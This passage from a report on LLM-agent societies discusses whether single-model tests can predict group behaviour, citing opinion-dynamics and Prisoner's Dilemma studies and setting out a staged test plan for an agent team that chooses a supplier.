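A substitute that predicts single decisions more accurately will probably, but not necessarily, forecast the group better. Itkin's follow-up, *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested this on 9,455 of the group discussions that El and colleagues had recorded. Each substitute first predicted agents' next opinions from the real record, then generated a whole discussion from the starting opinions alone.

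Information about neighbours' opinions improved predictions of individuals in all 16 combinations of model, question type and test setting, and improved forecasts of the group's average opinion in 14. Adding opinions from earlier rounds improved individual predictions in 15 of the 16, but brought no clear improvement for groups. In one case, which Itkin picked because it was so striking, the two measures moved in opposite directions. It used Llama 3.1 8B agents and new political statements on a new type of network:

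| What the substitute uses besides the agent's own opinions | Error for individual decisions (log loss) | Error for the group's average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| The group's average opinion | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| The average and neighbours' opinions | 0.145 | 0.531 |

This probably happens because errors accumulate once a substitute has to generate its peers' opinions itself, especially if it responds strongly to them.

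Even a perfect substitute couldn't predict every run. El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same personas, network and question, and the runs often ended differently. So they also checked how well their formula predicted the mix of outcomes, such as how often a majority held or switched sides. It was off by about 3 percentage points on average for maths questions and 5 for political statements. A developer could use a forecast like this to estimate how often a group will go wrong, though not in which runs.

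### Why a good average doesn't validate the agents

A group of agents can match the average behaviour of a human group without the individual agents behaving like the individual people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared nine open-weight models with people who had played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on a network. Each player chose one action per round and played it against all its neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. The prompts called the actions "green" and "brown" to make the game harder to recognise.

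Cooperation varied widely between models. The researchers chose the one closest to the human average, a version of Llama 4, to study more closely. As in human groups, cooperation in its groups fell after the first rounds and then levelled off, and the shape of the network made little difference.

| | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average cooperation, regular grid | 36.8% | 29.1% |
| Spread between individuals (standard deviation) | 17.0 points | 6.9 points |
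| Average cooperation, uneven network | 40.5% | 31.4% |
| Spread between individuals (standard deviation) | 15.8 points | 14.8 points |

The Llama and human groups resemble each other more in how cooperation changed over time than in its level, and choosing the best of nine models made some resemblance likely. Individual Llama agents differed from individual people much more than the groups did. On the grid, the agents were far more similar to one another than people were. After cooperating, their chance of cooperating again differed from people's by 39 percentage points on average, given the same share of cooperating neighbours. After they defected, having more cooperating neighbours shifted their chance of cooperating in the opposite direction from people's. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some of these measures closer to the human data, but large differences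 remained.

Agents that follow different rules can produce the same average rate of cooperation. Suppose that in one group, everyone cooperates with probability 0.4 whatever the others do. In a second group, everyone cooperates with probability 0.08 + 0.8x, where x is the share of players who cooperated in the last round. The second group settles where x = 0.08 + 0.8x, which gives x = 0.4, so both groups average 40% cooperation. If a fifth of the players in each group are then made to always cooperate, cooperation rises to 52% in the first group and 73% in the second. The original average isn't enough to predict which of these increases will occur.

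Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues asked whether language models can stand in for people. The same question arises when a formula stands in for a language model, especially when it is used to predict the effect of a change.

### Do groups always need their own tests?

Laustsen and colleagues conclude that developers must evaluate models in the combinations in which they will operate. Srinivasan and colleagues likewise warn that operators can't forecast a team's behaviour from single-agent evaluations. By contrast, *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* suggests that a group's behaviour could be predicted from measured responses before deployment, even when the group mixes models.

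Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a test of a single model. Srinivasan and colleagues compare a team with one agent that does the whole job, and Laustsen and colleagues show that a model's size and its consistency when alone are poor guides to its behaviour in a group. Neither of these is a test of a model's response function, but Laustsen and colleagues' experiment also measures part of that function, the response to a single dissenting peer. The size of the shift depended more on which model was responding than on which was dissenting, which is encouraging for the view that tests of a single model can predict group behaviour.

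But susceptibility also depended on which model was speaking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B was 17% to 79% less susceptible to other models than to copies of itself, depending on the task, while Llama 3.3 70B was 13% to 27% more susceptible. Researchers would therefore have to test each listener with each speaker. For seven models, that means 49 pairings, far fewer than the 8,008 possible teams of ten. Tests of pairs might still not show how an agent responds when it hears from several models at once.

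The better argument for testing groups directly is that a response function covers only what someone thought to measure. The cascade predictions failed when they left out the number of contacts, and TwinMarket failed without the right market. Each problem became apparent only through comparison with a full simulation or published results. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* proposes adding personas, then memory, until predicted and simulated groups agree, but checking that agreement also requires running groups.

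So groups need their own tests, but not for every size, starting point and mix of models. If a response function passes a few well-chosen comparisons, it can reasonably be used to predict group behaviour in the conditions between them. Predictions for very different conditions deserve less trust.

### What working teams add

No study covered here has measured a response function for a working team. In Srinivasan and colleagues' software, agents can have different roles, tools, contacts and starting tasks. Each agent works through a queue of assignments and messages, and reads and changes files that others also use. Its next action might be to write new code or ask the manager a question. Researchers therefore can't list every situation an agent might face or every action it might take, as they can in a naming game.

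Researchers could still test part of this with one agent. Suppose a coder in the sepsis task runs the whole program and finds that it misses patients because of a fault in another agent's part. Researchers could save the files and messages at that point, then run the model from there many times to see how often it fixes the fault. But this wouldn't measure how often any coder runs the whole program. That depends on how the manager divides the work and how each coder interprets its role, so researchers would have to observe the team.

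Testing a team on one task isn't enough either, because the single-versus-team gap can differ greatly between tasks, as it did for Mythos Preview.

### A test plan

Suppose a company wants a group of agents to choose between two suppliers, negotiate with the winner, and write the contract. The company can run the cheapest tests first and use the results to help decide which expensive ones to run.

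The company should first test which supplier the model chooses on its own, swapping the suppliers' names and order to separate a real preference from a habit of picking the first option. It should also record probabilities where the model provides them, since a single reply can look the same whether the model makes that choice 51% or 99% of the time.

The next step is to test how the model responds to peers and histories. The prompts should vary the number of peers separately from the share who agree. They should also include mixed records, because Llama 3.1's hidden lean towards one letter appeared with those. If the agents will reason before choosing in real use, they should also do so in the test. With 200 queries per situation, each estimate is accurate to within about 7 percentage points. This is enough to show roughly how the model responds, but it can miss much smaller biases that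 can decide the outcome in a large group.

The company can then fit a formula and simulate the supplier choice under many conditions:

- Group size should start at two and go beyond the planned number, since some reversals appear only above a certain size.
- The starting state should range from full support for one supplier to full support for the other. A group that picks the better supplier from an even split might keep the worse one if it starts there.
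- If the group will mix models, the simulation needs each model's responses to the others, in several proportions.
- The simulation should use the real pattern of contacts. Passaro and colleagues found that for most models, committed agents could overturn a convention more easily on a network than in a group where anyone could meet anyone.

The company should then write down its predictions and run real groups in a handful of these conditions. Some of these conditions should be close to a predicted tipping point, where a small error in the measured responses matters most. The company should compare the predictions with both individual choices and the final result, and include a simple baseline, such as agents that ignore each other. If the predictions fail, the company needs a better formula or more runs with real groups.

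The company can test the negotiation and the contract only by running the real team, with its actual roles, tools and files. It should compare the team with a single agent doing the whole job, using several different tasks. Even if none of n independent runs fails, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Thirty runs without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 10%, and lowering that upper bound to 1% takes about 300 such runs.

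A new model or a reworded prompt can change the response function, so either change is a reason to repeat the single-model tests. If the responses have changed, the company should also test the team again.
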